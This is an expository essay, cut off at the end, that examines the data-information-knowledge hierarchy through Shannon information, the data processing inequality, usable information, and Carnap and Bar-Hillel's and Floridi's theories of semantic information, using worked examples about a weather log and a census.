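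One of Bogen and Woodward's examples is an experiment to detect neutrinos, particles from the Sun that pass through almost everything. Physicists filled a vat with cleaning fluid, in which a neutrino occasionally turns a chlorine atom into radioactive argon. They flushed out the argon and detected its decay with a Geiger counter, which produced what Bogen and Woodward call "splodges" on a screen. Interpreting the splodges took chemistry, nuclear physics and a theory of neutrinos. The physicists wanted to test their understanding of the Sun's interior. They found only about a third of the neutrinos that their models predicted, a result they had not expected even though they had designed every part of the apparatus.

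The explanation, which took decades to establish, was that neutrinos change type on their way to Earth and the vat could detect only one type. The models of the Sun were roughly right, but physicists had assumed something wrong about neutrinos. So the background theory was partly wrong in this case, and Kosso's independence is a matter of degree. Even so, the physicists could discover the mistake partly because the low count persisted when they repeated the measurement.

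Records can also outlast the theories of the people who made them. Late in the second century, Chinese astronomers recorded a "guest star" that appeared and later vanished. They had no concept of a supernova, the explosion of a star, but modern astronomers think they saw one and have tried to match the record with the remains of particular explosions. Floridi cites a similar case from David Hume, who used reports that a winter in ancient Rome had been severe enough to destroy the trees as evidence that Italy had become warmer since antiquity. Hume remarked that the ancient writers gave this information "without intending it".

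Bogen and Woodward consider this kind of stability normal. Fundamental theories often change dramatically, but this seldom undermines the evidence for phenomena, because scientists can usually judge whether data are reliable without fully explaining how the data arose. Boyd's *Evidence Enriched* likewise proposes a conception of evidence meant to explain how evidence accumulates while theories change, and how the same evidence can constrain competing theories. But rereading an old record still takes knowledge. Astronomers who use the guest star record have to convert an ancient calendar and identify ancient constellations, and Hume had to judge whether the Roman annals were trustworthy.

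### A kind of thing or a role

A "record" here is the mark that an instrument or observer leaves, and a "datum" is whatever somebody reasons from. The log's "30" is a record because a sensor produced it on 14 July, and no later use can change that. It is a datum when somebody starts from it to answer a question. The caretaker's average of 27 is not a record, since no instrument registered it, but it is a datum in the climatologist's column. Data are therefore a role, which records often fill and other things can fill too. Leonelli (2018), in *What Distinguishes Data from Models?*, similarly separates data from models by what researchers do with them. Researchers use data as evidence and models to represent a particular phenomenon.

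This supports the weak form of distinctness that Ackoff's remark about function commits him to. Dependence also holds, but in both directions. Knowing a circuit's voltage by measurement requires a reading, and getting the reading requires somebody's knowledge of meters. A pyramid cannot show this, because each layer rests only on the layers below.

The order from data to knowledge holds within a single inquiry, where the reading usually comes before the answer. It doesn't explain how people first acquired knowledge, because it is circular in the same way as Moukdad's definitions. Tuomi can avoid the circle by saying that the earliest knowledge came from handling things, long before anyone kept records. People surely knew that fire burns before they wrote down any temperatures. But Tuomi's order doesn't fit the physicists with the vat of cleaning fluid, who had the count first and learned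 what it meant later. Whether even feeling heat requires earlier knowledge is a question for experiments on perception.

The gas thermometer doesn't support the claim that data include knowledge, or the claim that knowledge includes data. The number "30" depends on the gas law, but nobody could recover the law from the number. Tuomi's title doesn't establish a reversed ranking either, because which of the two is more useful depends on the task. The payroll program needs the row that puts Maria in Lyon, while a friend who wants to visit her on a Saturday needs the sentence about Porto.

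## Does processing data create information?

Textbooks answer yes by definition, because they call data information once somebody has processed them in the right way. Communication engineers use a measure of information that allows a proof supporting the opposite answer. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced this measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He wanted to know how a receiver can reproduce, exactly or nearly, a message sent from another place. He set aside what messages mean, calling these "semantic aspects" "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph line has to work for every message a sender might choose, so its designer needs to know which messages are possible and how likely each one is, but not what they mean.

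### Entropy and mutual information

If all the possible messages are equally likely, Shannon's measure is the logarithm of their number. A logarithm to base 2 gives the result in bits. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and three switches store three bits, because together they have eight possible settings and log₂ 8 = 3. When some messages are likelier than others, the measure is the entropy:

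H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X is whatever is uncertain, x is one of its possible values, p(x) is the probability of that value, and Σ means adding up the terms for all values. Suppose it rains on half of all days at the weather station. X is then either rain or dry, each with probability 0.5, and its entropy is 1 bit. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because a guess of "dry" is nearly always right.

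Entropy describes the uncertainty before anyone has looked at the log. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who has seen Y, which here is the log's entry for the day. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is the number of bits by which a signal reduces uncertainty about something, whatever the signal means. It is never negative, and it is symmetric, so Y reduces uncertainty about X by as much as X reduces uncertainty about Y, as Tulsiani (2025) shows in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*. From here on, "Shannon information" means mutual information.

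Suppose the station's rain sensor is wrong on one day in ten, at random. After an entry of "rain", the probability that it rained is 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. An entry of "dry" leaves the same uncertainty. The log therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about each day's weather.

This is less than nine-tenths of a bit, although nine entries in ten are right, because the receiver does not know which entries are wrong. Shannon considered simply subtracting the errors and rejected the idea for this reason. Subtraction also gives absurd results: a broken sensor that logged "rain" or "dry" at random would still be right half the time, so it would be counted as providing half a bit a day, while the formula gives zero.

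### Weaver's three levels

The mathematician Warren Weaver, who explained the theory to a wider public in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), warned readers not to confuse information in this sense with meaning. If a sender has to choose between two equally likely messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes", the choice involves one bit, and a transmitter can send either with a single digit. He added that crediting one bit to either message by itself is misleading, because the measure applies to the whole situation in which the sender chooses.

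Noise can raise the entropy of a record without making it more informative in the everyday sense. In a desert where it rains about one day in a hundred, a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time logs "rain" on almost 11 percent of days, mostly by mistake. The entropy of its log is 0.49 bits a day, six times that of the weather itself, but the log's mutual information with the weather is only about 0.02 bits. Weaver called the rest "spurious". *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the same distinction, holding that a noisy channel creates information, but none about the earlier message.

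Weaver divided the problems of communication into three levels:

- Level A, the technical problem: how accurately can people transmit symbols?
- Level B, the semantic problem: how precisely do the symbols convey the intended meaning?
- Level C, the effectiveness problem: how well does the received meaning lead to the desired conduct?

Weaver's levels resemble Ackoff's scheme, with symbols at the bottom and action at the top, but they are three questions about the same message, not stages that each turn into the next. If the weather service wires the caretaker "frost tonight", one can ask whether the letters arrived intact, whether she understood them as the sender intended, and whether she drained the outdoor pipes. Weaver even suspected that the separation into levels was "artificial and undesirable", since the theory of level A is partly a theory of the other two.

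Weaver's levels B and C do depend on level A. Whatever limits accuracy at level A also limits the other two, because a receiver can interpret and act on only what gets through. But a message can still be understood with some letters wrong. English is about half redundant by Shannon's estimate, so the caretaker will understand "frast tonight".

### The data processing inequality

Now suppose that a clerk at the weather station turns the log into a typed summary, Z, without looking at the weather again. In the language of probability, X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, which means that Z depends on the weather only through the log. The *data processing inequality* applies to every such case:

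I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof takes a few lines in lecture notes from UMass, the University of Massachusetts. It uses the chain rule, by which the information in a pair equals the information in one member plus whatever the other member adds. One can take the pair of log and summary in either order:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is how much someone who already has the log can learn about the weather from the summary. It is zero because the clerk worked from the log alone. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y).

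Suppose the clerk types the wrong word for one day in ten. The summary is right if the sensor and clerk are both right (probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both are wrong and the errors cancel (probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). It is therefore wrong on 18 percent of days. That leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the weather, so the summary carries about 0.32 bits, compared with 0.53 in the log.

The clerk has passed on about 60 percent of the information. Mathematicians have refined the inequality to put a ceiling on this share. For a step that flips one in ten yes-or-no entries, the ceiling is 64 percent, however good or bad the sensor was. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) reviews such results and compares information to a physical quantity that noise can destroy but nothing can create.

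Processing can at best preserve the information that data carry about a question. Copying the log exactly does this, and sometimes a summary does too. In one of Tulsiani's exercises, someone picks one of two coins with different odds of heads and tosses it many times. The number of heads gives as much information about which coin was picked as the full sequence does, because the order of the tosses doesn't bear on the question. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. The caretaker's 27 similarly keeps all the log's information about the July average, though it loses most of the information about 14 July.

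An analogous law covers single texts and numbers that have no probabilities attached. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), which Leonid Levin first published in 1984, proves the law and summarizes the idea as "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

If information means Shannon information, the hierarchy's step from data to information cannot add any. The raw log contains at least as much information about the weather as anything that people or computers make from it alone. This rules out one reading of the sequence claim, that processing produces new information. It supports dependence, because if a log is unrelated to the weather, any summary made from it alone will be too.

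The phrase "from it alone" matters because most people who interpret data also use something else. A meteorologist who corrects the log with readings from a neighbouring town may end up with more than 0.53 bits, but she is using two sources. Prior knowledge can also be more informative when combined with data than by itself. Suppose the station writes two digits a day. A random device picks the first, 0 or 1. The second is the same as the first if the day is dry, and different if it rains. Tulsiani uses a triple of this kind to show that either digit alone carries zero bits about the weather, while the two together carry one bit. If only the caretaker has the list of first digits, she learns nothing about the weather from it alone, and everybody else learns nothing from the published second digits. With both, she knows the weather exactly. The inequality still holds, but her limit is the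 information in the digits and her list together. This gives an exact form to the point about voltmeters, that somebody may learn nothing from a reading without knowing how to read it.

### Information that a reader cannot use

The inequality seems to conflict with ordinary experience. Companies pay analysts to study figures the companies already have, and presumably learn something from the analysts' work. The usual reply is that mutual information is defined as if the reader could do any calculation without effort. Shannon noticed a problem of this kind. A machine that calculates the digits of π has an entropy of zero, so in theory nobody needs to transmit its output, since the receiver could build a second machine to calculate the same digits. He conceded that building one may be impractical.

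*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encryption as its main example. In the RSA system, anybody may know the key for encrypting a message, but decrypting it requires a second, secret key. The public key determines the secret one, so a reader with unlimited time could work it out. For that reader, an encrypted report is as informative as the original. For any real reader without the secret key, it is almost uninformative until somebody decrypts it. By contrast, if the first digits are missing from the two-digit log, no amount of calculation would recover them.

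Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors. A predictor receives a record y, or no record, and assigns a probability to each possible x. If it gave probability p to what actually happened, the penalty is −log₂ p, so 0.5 costs 1 bit and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. H_V(X|Y) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach with the record, and H_V(X) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

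I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Otherwise the direction of prediction matters, because predicting X from Y may be easy when predicting Y from X is hard. Xu and colleagues also require V to include the option of ignoring the record, which keeps usable information from being negative. If X and Y are independent, usable information is zero for every V, so no calculation can make a record useful for predicting something independent of it.

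The two-digit log shows how calculation can increase usable information. Suppose the building's cooling system has a controller that can read only one column of the log. The two columns together have 1 bit of mutual information with the weather, but either column alone leaves the chance of rain at one half. The controller's lowest average penalty is therefore 1 bit with or without the log, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose a program replaces the first digit with 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they match. The first column then shows whether it rained, and the controller's penalty falls to zero. Usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information has stayed at 1 bit.

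*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) helps to explain why the inequality fails for the controller. It proves a version of the inequality for any way of scoring decisions among finitely many options, provided that the reader may use any decision rule. Such a reader, given the log, can do the clerk's processing herself and then decide as a reader of the summary would, so she can always do at least as well with the log as with the summary. The controller cannot do this because it cannot compare columns. Processing can help it because of this limit, not because of the choice of penalty.

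Researchers can also measure usable information for single entries, using the definition in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which calls such information "observer-relative". A correct entry from the rain sensor is worth log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. A wrong one is worth −2.32 bits, because the reader would have predicted better that day without it. Nine correct entries and one wrong one average 0.53 bits, the same figure as before.

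### Limited readers in recent research

A mathematics problem determines its answer, so working through the steps adds no Shannon information about the answer. But recent language models depend on writing out these steps, as a "chain of thought", before they answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lose 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on competition problems when researchers erase the chain. The paper treats one pass through the network as a circuit of fixed depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider but doesn't let it carry out more steps in sequence. When the model writes down a result and reads it back, the next pass can build on that result.

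Processing can also help when examples, rather than computing power, are scarce. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) study a program that sorts long lists of noisy measurements into two groups. It averages the labelled examples of each group and assigns a new list to the group with the nearer average. With unlimited examples, the program sorts as well as possible, and no processing can help. They prove that with any finite number, a suitable reduction of the measurements lowers their estimate of the program's error. With 1,000 measurements per list, ten examples per group and group centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 30 percent. Reducing the 1,000 measurements to 100 without moving the centres closer together lowers the error rate to about 10 percent, against a theoretical best of 2 percent.

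This gain is real, but it depends on knowing which reduction keeps the two groups apart, as well as on the twenty labelled examples. Turgeman and Tirer show that a program can learn this from many unlabelled items, which are additional data.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and argue that computation creates information for any reader with limited time. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. The rules and the training procedure are short and fixed, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They think this conclusion misses the point. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), calculation can give a limited reader access to consequences already implicit in fixed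 data, but it cannot produce information about an outside mechanism from nothing. AlphaZero could work out good strategy from the rules of chess, but the cooling controller cannot work out yesterday's weather from anything inside it.

Finzi and colleagues also criticise usable information because it limits the effort of applying a predictor but not the effort of finding one, so V may include predictors that nobody could train in practice. They set a single time budget for both, and use a method related to data compression to estimate how much structure a reader can extract within it.

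Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from its random starting state. The starting state completely determines the result, so a reader with unlimited computing power could predict it exactly. Under rule 15, the models soon learned to predict the result. Under rule 30 they made no progress, as if the output were random. Under rule 54 they improved slowly with more computing power and extracted a good deal of structure. The three programs are almost identical and do the same amount of processing, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Processing data therefore does not guarantee a step up from data to information.

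### Gains for particular readers

The concept of usable information lets a defender of the hierarchy say again that processing adds something, but the gain depends on the reader as well as the content. If the clerk translates the station's report from English into Portuguese, its usable information rises for somebody who reads only Portuguese and falls for somebody who reads only English. Translating it back reverses both changes, so neither version is higher in the hierarchy. Encryption leaves the report as useful as before to anyone who can decrypt it and makes it useless to everyone else. This supports the claim that data, information and knowledge are distinct only in the sense that they play different roles, and it gives no ranking that holds for all readers.

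A more capable reader may even find less structure in the same data. In a second experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out the rows in between. As computing power increased, the direct models learned more about the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Beyond a certain point, the models that wrote out the rows in between did better and the measured structure dropped sharply, probably because these models had learned the simple rule itself and no longer needed information about the patterns.

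This dependence on the reader fits Ackoff's definition of information more easily than most textbook definitions, because for him information answers somebody's question. By that definition, a company that labels one database "data" and another "information" would also have to say who the information is for and which question it answers.

A defender could name a standard reader, such as an ordinary office employee, and claim that processing usually increases the information that person can use. This is plausible, because people process data in order to use them. But readers' abilities change. Once an employee has learned to compare the two columns of the rain log, she can learn as much from the original as from the processed version, so the gain from processing disappears even though neither document has changed.

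## Is information data with meaning, and must it be true?

Usable information depends on what a reader can work out, but like Shannon information it is a number of bits and leaves out what a record means. Information systems textbooks include meaning in their definitions. Floridi's *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (2005) quotes formulas from them such as "Information equals data plus meaning". Information in this sense is semantic information, or meaningful content about something. If the formula is right, data become information by gaining a meaning, and processing must supply that meaning in the hierarchy.

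### A flat battery

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Floridi turns such formulas into what he calls the general definition of information. Something is information, understood as semantic content, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It consists of one or more data.
- The data are well formed.
- The well-formed data are meaningful.

His example is a car that won't start on a Monday morning. The driver turns the key, but the engine stays silent and a red light flashes on the dashboard. She calls a garage, and the mechanic tells her the manual explains how to start the engine with jump leads, cables that connect a flat battery to a charged one. She borrows a set from her neighbour, follows the manual's pictures and drives to work.

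The flashing light and the engine's silence are both data by Floridi's definition. To count as information, data must also be well formed, which means they follow the rules of the system they belong to, such as grammar or the drawing conventions by which the manual shows two cars side by side and not one on top of the other. The data must also have a meaning in that system, as the light does because engineers made it a sign of a low battery. Nobody has to understand the meaning at the time. Floridi counts Egyptian hieroglyphs as information even when no one could read them, which puts him with the members of Zins's panel who locate information in public signs.

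The definition supports the claim that information depends on data, because it rules out information without data, but it doesn't support the claim that data comes first. The light is both a datum and a piece of information from its first flash, so nobody has to process the data to get the information.

The first condition makes information consist of data, but this again seems to be dependence rather than literal inclusion. Floridi holds that the same information can appear in English or another language, in words or in pictures. A German car might display "Batterie leer" where this one flashes a light. The two displays share no marks, so if they carry the same information, that information can't literally contain the marks of either, though it still needs some data.

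Floridi distinguishes factual information, such as that the battery is flat, from instructional information, such as that the driver should recharge it. Instructions, such as a car manual's "only use batteries with the same rated voltage", are neither true nor false. For Ackoff, turning information into instructions takes knowledge, so the manual's information came from its writers' knowledge and not the other way round.

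The second condition, that the data be well formed, causes a problem that *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (de Medeiros, 2026) illustrates with the Voynich Manuscript, an illustrated book that nobody has deciphered. Its symbols recur in patterns like those of a language, but nobody can say whether they are well formed because nobody knows the rules. Data are well formed only relative to a set of rules, and those rules are themselves informational, so de Medeiros concludes that the definition of information presupposes what it should explain.

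This limits what the definition can explain without making it wrong, since hieroglyphs followed their rules even when no living person knew them. Floridi calls the question of how data first acquire a meaning one of the hardest in semantics, and sets it aside. The definition applies only to data that already have a meaning, so a defender of the hierarchy can't cite it as evidence that processing turns meaningless data into meaningful information.

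### Counting the possibilities that a sentence excludes

If information is meaningful content, we should be able to say how much of it a sentence has. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, proposed that a sentence has more content the more possibilities it rules out. They defined the content of a sentence as, in effect, the set of possible worlds in which it is false. To make this exact, they used small artificial languages in which one can list every possible world.

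Their example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, here called Alex, Bo and Chris. The census records only whether each is male or female and whether each is young or old. That leaves four possibilities per person and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible worlds. They then measured content in two ways:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = log₂ [1 / (1 − cont(s))] = −log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of the sentence s before anyone has any evidence. The simplest choice is to treat all 64 worlds as equally likely, which makes p(s) the share of worlds in which s is true.

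| Sentence | Worlds in which it is true | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex is female | 32 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Exactly two of the three are female | 24 | 0.63 | 1.4 |
| Alex is a young man and Bo is a young woman | 4 | 0.94 | 4 |
| The complete census result | 1 | 0.98 | 6 |
| A denial of one complete result | 63 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

There are two measures because people expect amounts of information to add up, and each measure adds up under different conditions. "Alex is female" and "Bo is male" have 1 bit each by inf and 2 bits together. By cont they have 0.5 each but only 0.75 together, because both sentences exclude the 16 worlds in which Alex is male and Bo is female, and cont counts those worlds once. The formula for inf looks like Shannon's, but its probabilities come from the possibilities the language can describe, not from how often a sender uses a message.

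"Alex is male and Alex is female" is true in none of the 64 worlds, so p = 0, cont = 1 (the maximum) and inf = −log₂ 0, which is infinite. A contradiction therefore carries more information than the complete census. "Alex is male or Alex is female" is true in all 64 worlds, so p = 1, and both cont and inf are zero. They are also zero for every truth of logic and, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out, for "17 × 19 = 323".

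They accepted both results. Semantic information as they defined it doesn't imply truth, and a contradiction "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true." Their theory describes an ideal receiver who has a perfect memory and already knows all of logic and arithmetic. They allowed that for real people a theorem might, in some other sense, carry quite a lot of information. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later called the second result a "scandal of deduction", because it implies that no valid argument tells anyone anything new. According to de Medeiros, Floridi and the logician Marcello D'Agostino answered him in 2009 by relating the information in a conclusion to the computation needed to extract it from the premises. Usable information corrects Shannon's measure in much the same way.

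Carnap and Bar-Hillel measure what a sentence adds to a person's information by subtracting the information she had from the information she has afterwards. Suppose a clerk has the complete census, counts the women and reports that exactly two of the three inhabitants are female. Her report follows from the census, so it adds 6 − 6 = 0 bits for an ideal receiver who has the census. On its own, the report has 1.4 bits, while the census has 6. Ackoff would call the census data and the answer "two" information, but by either measure the information has less content than the data it came from. If more content meant more value, data would rank above information, the reverse of the pyramid's order.

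### Distance from the truth

Few philosophers accepted the result about contradictions as readily as Carnap and Bar-Hillel did. Some writers gave every contradiction a value of zero, and others left impossible cases out of the calculation. Floridi thinks the result shows the deeper mistake of treating information as independent of truth. He adds a fourth condition to the general definition, that the data must be truthful. He prefers "truthful" to "true" because a map can be information, and people don't usually call maps true.

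He then measures how informative a sentence is by comparing it with the actual situation. Θ (theta) is the distance between the two. It is 0 for a sentence that describes the situation exactly. It rises to 1 for a sentence that is true whatever happens, and falls to −1 for a contradiction. The degree of informativeness is:

ι = 1 − Θ²

In one of Floridi's examples, exactly three guests will come to dinner tonight. "There will be three guests" has Θ = 0 and scores 1. "There may or may not be some guests" has Θ = 1 and scores 0. Floridi assumes Θ = 0.25 for "There will be some guests", which gives a score of 1 − 0.25², or about 0.94. A contradiction has Θ = −1 and also scores 0, so it is as uninformative as a logical truth.

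The paradox seems to be gone, but the zero follows from values that Floridi chose. De Medeiros notes that Floridi stipulated 1 for a logical truth and −1 for a contradiction, on the grounds that a logical truth fits every situation and a contradiction fits none. That reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the fourth condition. The formula would give a contradiction zero even if ordinary false sentences counted as information. Nor is the measure evidence for the condition, because Floridi built the condition into his theory. *Notes on the Floridian Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* quotes the requirements he set in advance, one of which is that truth must be a necessary feature of information. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, judges the theory on its own terms and concludes that it doesn't remove the paradox at all.

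The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a harder case. A caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. One informant tells her that 201 will come, which is false, and another that between 100 and 200 will come, which is true. The false report is more informative, because cooking for 201 would waste only one meal, while cooking for 150, the middle of the range, would leave fifty people hungry.

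Floridi's measure can be consistent with her view. If the distance of the false report is its error as a share of the true number, then Θ = −1/200 and the report scores 0.999975. If the range gets the same distance as "some guests", 0.25, it scores 0.94. Yet by the fourth condition the range is semantic information and the false report is not. Floridi accepts this because he separates being informative from being information.

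Floridi also has a reply to the thought that the caterer surely got some information from "201". In his 2005 paper he considers a host who hears that three guests are coming when the true number is two. The false number is more useful than the true statement that there will be fewer than a thousand guests. He explains this by the host's knowledge that the source is seldom wrong by much. The caterer is in the same position if she reads "201" as "201, give or take a few". That reading is true, so she has information, although it isn't quite what her informant told her.

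This works well for head counts but is harder to apply to scientific models, which are the main case for de Medeiros. The gas law that thermometer makers used treats molecules as points without size, which no molecule is. Physicists can truthfully say that its predictions for air are correct to within a small margin. But the model can't be split into a true part and a false part, because without the false assumption it is no longer the model that produced the predictions. Under the fourth condition, a physics textbook's chapter on ideal gases would contain a good deal that isn't information, and de Medeiros doubts that any physicist would describe it that way.

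### The case for requiring truth

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Paul Grice both held that false information is not a kind of information. Dretske compared it to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck, and Grice wrote that it "just is not information". Frické applies the same reasoning to data when he compares mistaken data with counterfeit money.

Floridi tries to turn the comparison into a test of whether a phrase can be split into two true statements. A male constable is male and is a constable, but a false constable isn't a constable at all. "False proposition" can be split, since "The earth has two moons" is a proposition and is false. Floridi denies that "false information" can be split in the same way. He thinks it would be a mistake to call the sentence information about the number of the earth's moons and then add that it is false.

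The test shows how people who already share Floridi's view use the word "information". Someone who thinks that information can be false will say that the sentence is information about the earth's moons, that the information is wrong, and that the phrase therefore splits. The comparison with ducks has a related weakness, because a decoy can't do most of what a duck does, while a false weather report does everything that a true one does until someone checks the weather.

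Floridi's other argument is about how information gets lost. If a vandal inserted "not" into every sentence of an encyclopedia, most people would say he had destroyed information. But if false sentences count as information, the encyclopedia holds as much as before. Floridi finds this implausible, though he admits it isn't logically impossible. An opponent can say that the vandal destroyed true information, which is the kind the encyclopedia's readers wanted. This reply answers the argument, but it concedes that people who worry about losing information usually care about its truth.

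Some information systems researchers also hold that information must be true. According to the revised encyclopedia entry, John Mingers anticipated this requirement in the 1990s, and Mingers and Standing argued in 2018 for a single definition of information that includes it. The textbook formula "data plus meaning" is therefore disputed even in information systems, the field it comes from.

### The case against it

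James Fetzer, replying to Floridi in 2004, pointed to theories that turned out to be false but were useful to science, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Researchers reasoned with it and designed experiments around it. Saying they had no information seems to describe their work badly.

Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2010 from biology and cognitive science that information need not be true. Organisms often act on signals that mislead them, and scientists explain their behavior by what the signals indicate. A trout that bites an angler's artificial fly would be an example. Its eyes and brain process the fly as they would an insect, so a biologist who may speak of information only in the insect's case needs two explanations for one process. Nir Fresco and Michaelis Michael argued similarly in 2016 that human minds process true and false messages in the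 same way, so truth is a standard for judging messages and not part of what makes them information.

Dinneen and Brauner (2015), in *Practical and Philosophical Considerations for Defining Information as Well-formed, Meaningful Data*, defend the general definition for use in libraries, without the fourth condition that information must be true. Librarians catalogue, shelve and lend novels, poems, and books on astrology and abandoned theories of nature just as they do works of fact. If information had to be true, a librarian couldn't tell whether a book contained information without first settling whether its claims were correct. Dinneen and Brauner suggest counting whatever is true as information, along with some things that aren't true.

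This is a good argument about how librarians should use the word "information". It doesn't address Floridi's concern, which is what a person needs in order to know something. He has said it would be pedantic to impose the truth condition on computer scientists who talk about software. Dinneen and Brauner borrow his example of grocers, who may sell tomatoes as vegetables although they are fruit.

Two objections don't depend on anyone's purposes. One comes from Thomas Ferguson, who in 2015 considered the sentence "This sentence carries no information." If it carries none, it is true, so it meets the fourth condition and is information. If it does carry information, it is false, so by the fourth condition it isn't information. Ferguson didn't think this refuted the theory, but it is awkward that a condition Floridi introduced to escape one paradox helps to produce another.

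The other objection is that the truth condition is unnecessary. Björn Lundgren argued in 2019 that one can deal with contradictions simply by distinguishing being information from being informative, which Floridi does anyway. A contradiction can then be meaningful without informing anyone, so the truth condition is no longer needed for its original purpose. Lundgren would still keep true information as a special kind. Pieter Adriaans, in *A critical analysis of Floridi's theory of semantic information* (2010), would drop the concept of semantic information altogether, because in his view modern information theory can account for truth, knowledge and meaning without it.

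The 2026 reassessment by de Medeiros rejects Floridi's account, mainly because his formula conflicts with his requirement that information be true. The formula gives the caterer's "201" a high score, which the requirement then discards, though nothing in the formula calls for this. De Medeiros also objects that the measure needs one definite situation to compare a sentence with, and that many sentences don't supply one. The traditional example is "The present King of France is bald." Another is that the average European household uses 4,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, since no household is the average one. The second example is weak, because the sentence is true if total consumption divided by the number of households comes to 4,200. Similarly, the caretaker's figure of 27 degrees for July can be right or wrong even if no day reached exactly 27.

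De Medeiros proposes replacing the condition with a scale from 0 to 1 for how adequate a statement is for the context in which it is used. On this scale, "201" would be nearly perfect for a caterer and useless to an auditor who has to certify the exact attendance. De Medeiros presents this only as a direction for research, and nobody has said how to calculate the values.

### The step that needs the truth

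Suppose the sun heats the weather station's sensor, so that it logs every July high four degrees above the real one. The caretaker's average comes out at 27 degrees when the true average is 23.

If information must be true, her 27 isn't information about July, and sorting the log, charting it or checking her arithmetic won't change that. A caretaker in another town, with the same thirty-one numbers from a sound sensor, gets information from the same calculation. The difference between the two cases is the state of a sensor that neither woman has looked at. Distinctness then holds in a way that Ackoff didn't intend. He said that data and information differ in function, but the first caretaker uses the wrong 27 to answer her question and set her thermostat exactly as she would use a right one. The wrong 27 also has no place in the pyramid, because it is meaningful, and so more than raw data,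 but isn't information.

False data can lead to a true result. If a sensor reads two degrees high on one day and two degrees low on another, the errors cancel and the average is right. Floridi allows for such cases. The false "three guests" implies the true "more than one guest", and he counts only the second as information. But the average is calculated the same way whether or not the errors cancel, so correcting the caretaker's 27 on purpose requires a second source, such as a good thermometer next to the sensor.

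If information may be false, the caretaker's 27 is information, and the textbooks' first step, from data to information, still holds. The next step, from information to knowledge, then fails, because knowledge has to be true and no further processing will turn her false information into knowledge of the average. Knowledge could include only the true part of information, but the caretaker can't find out which part is true by processing it.

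So the dispute over the word "information" settles less than it seems to. Whichever side is right, a person who ends up knowing the July average needs a true figure, and at some step between the log and her knowledge, something other than processing has to account for its truth. Floridi puts that step between data and information, and Dinneen and Brauner's definition leaves it between information and knowledge. Frické, who requires data to be true, puts it before data, below the pyramid.

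This applies to know-that, but Ackoff's know-how can come from a false log. A caretaker who works for years from the overheated sensor may learn that the building stays comfortable if she starts the cooling whenever the log reaches 27. Her rule works because the sensor is always wrong by the same amount. The log also carries as much Shannon information about the air as an accurate one would, since each reading still corresponds to exactly one temperature. If information must be true, she has acquired Ackoff's knowledge from a log that contains no information about how hot it was. Floridi could reply that she relies on true information, namely that the tenants are comfortable when she follows her rule. She does, but she learned this from the tenants rather than from the log.

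## Can mathematics separate the pattern in data from the noise?

An overheated sensor can produce a log as regular as an accurate sensor's. Mathematicians can measure that regularity without asking whether the readings are true, and their work comes closest to formally dividing data into a meaningful part and a remainder. If this division succeeds, a defender of the hierarchy could say that the meaningful part is the information in the data, or even the knowledge, and that processing consists of removing the rest.

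### The shortest program

The division rests on an idea that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x of zeros and ones is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random, because a short program can compute them.

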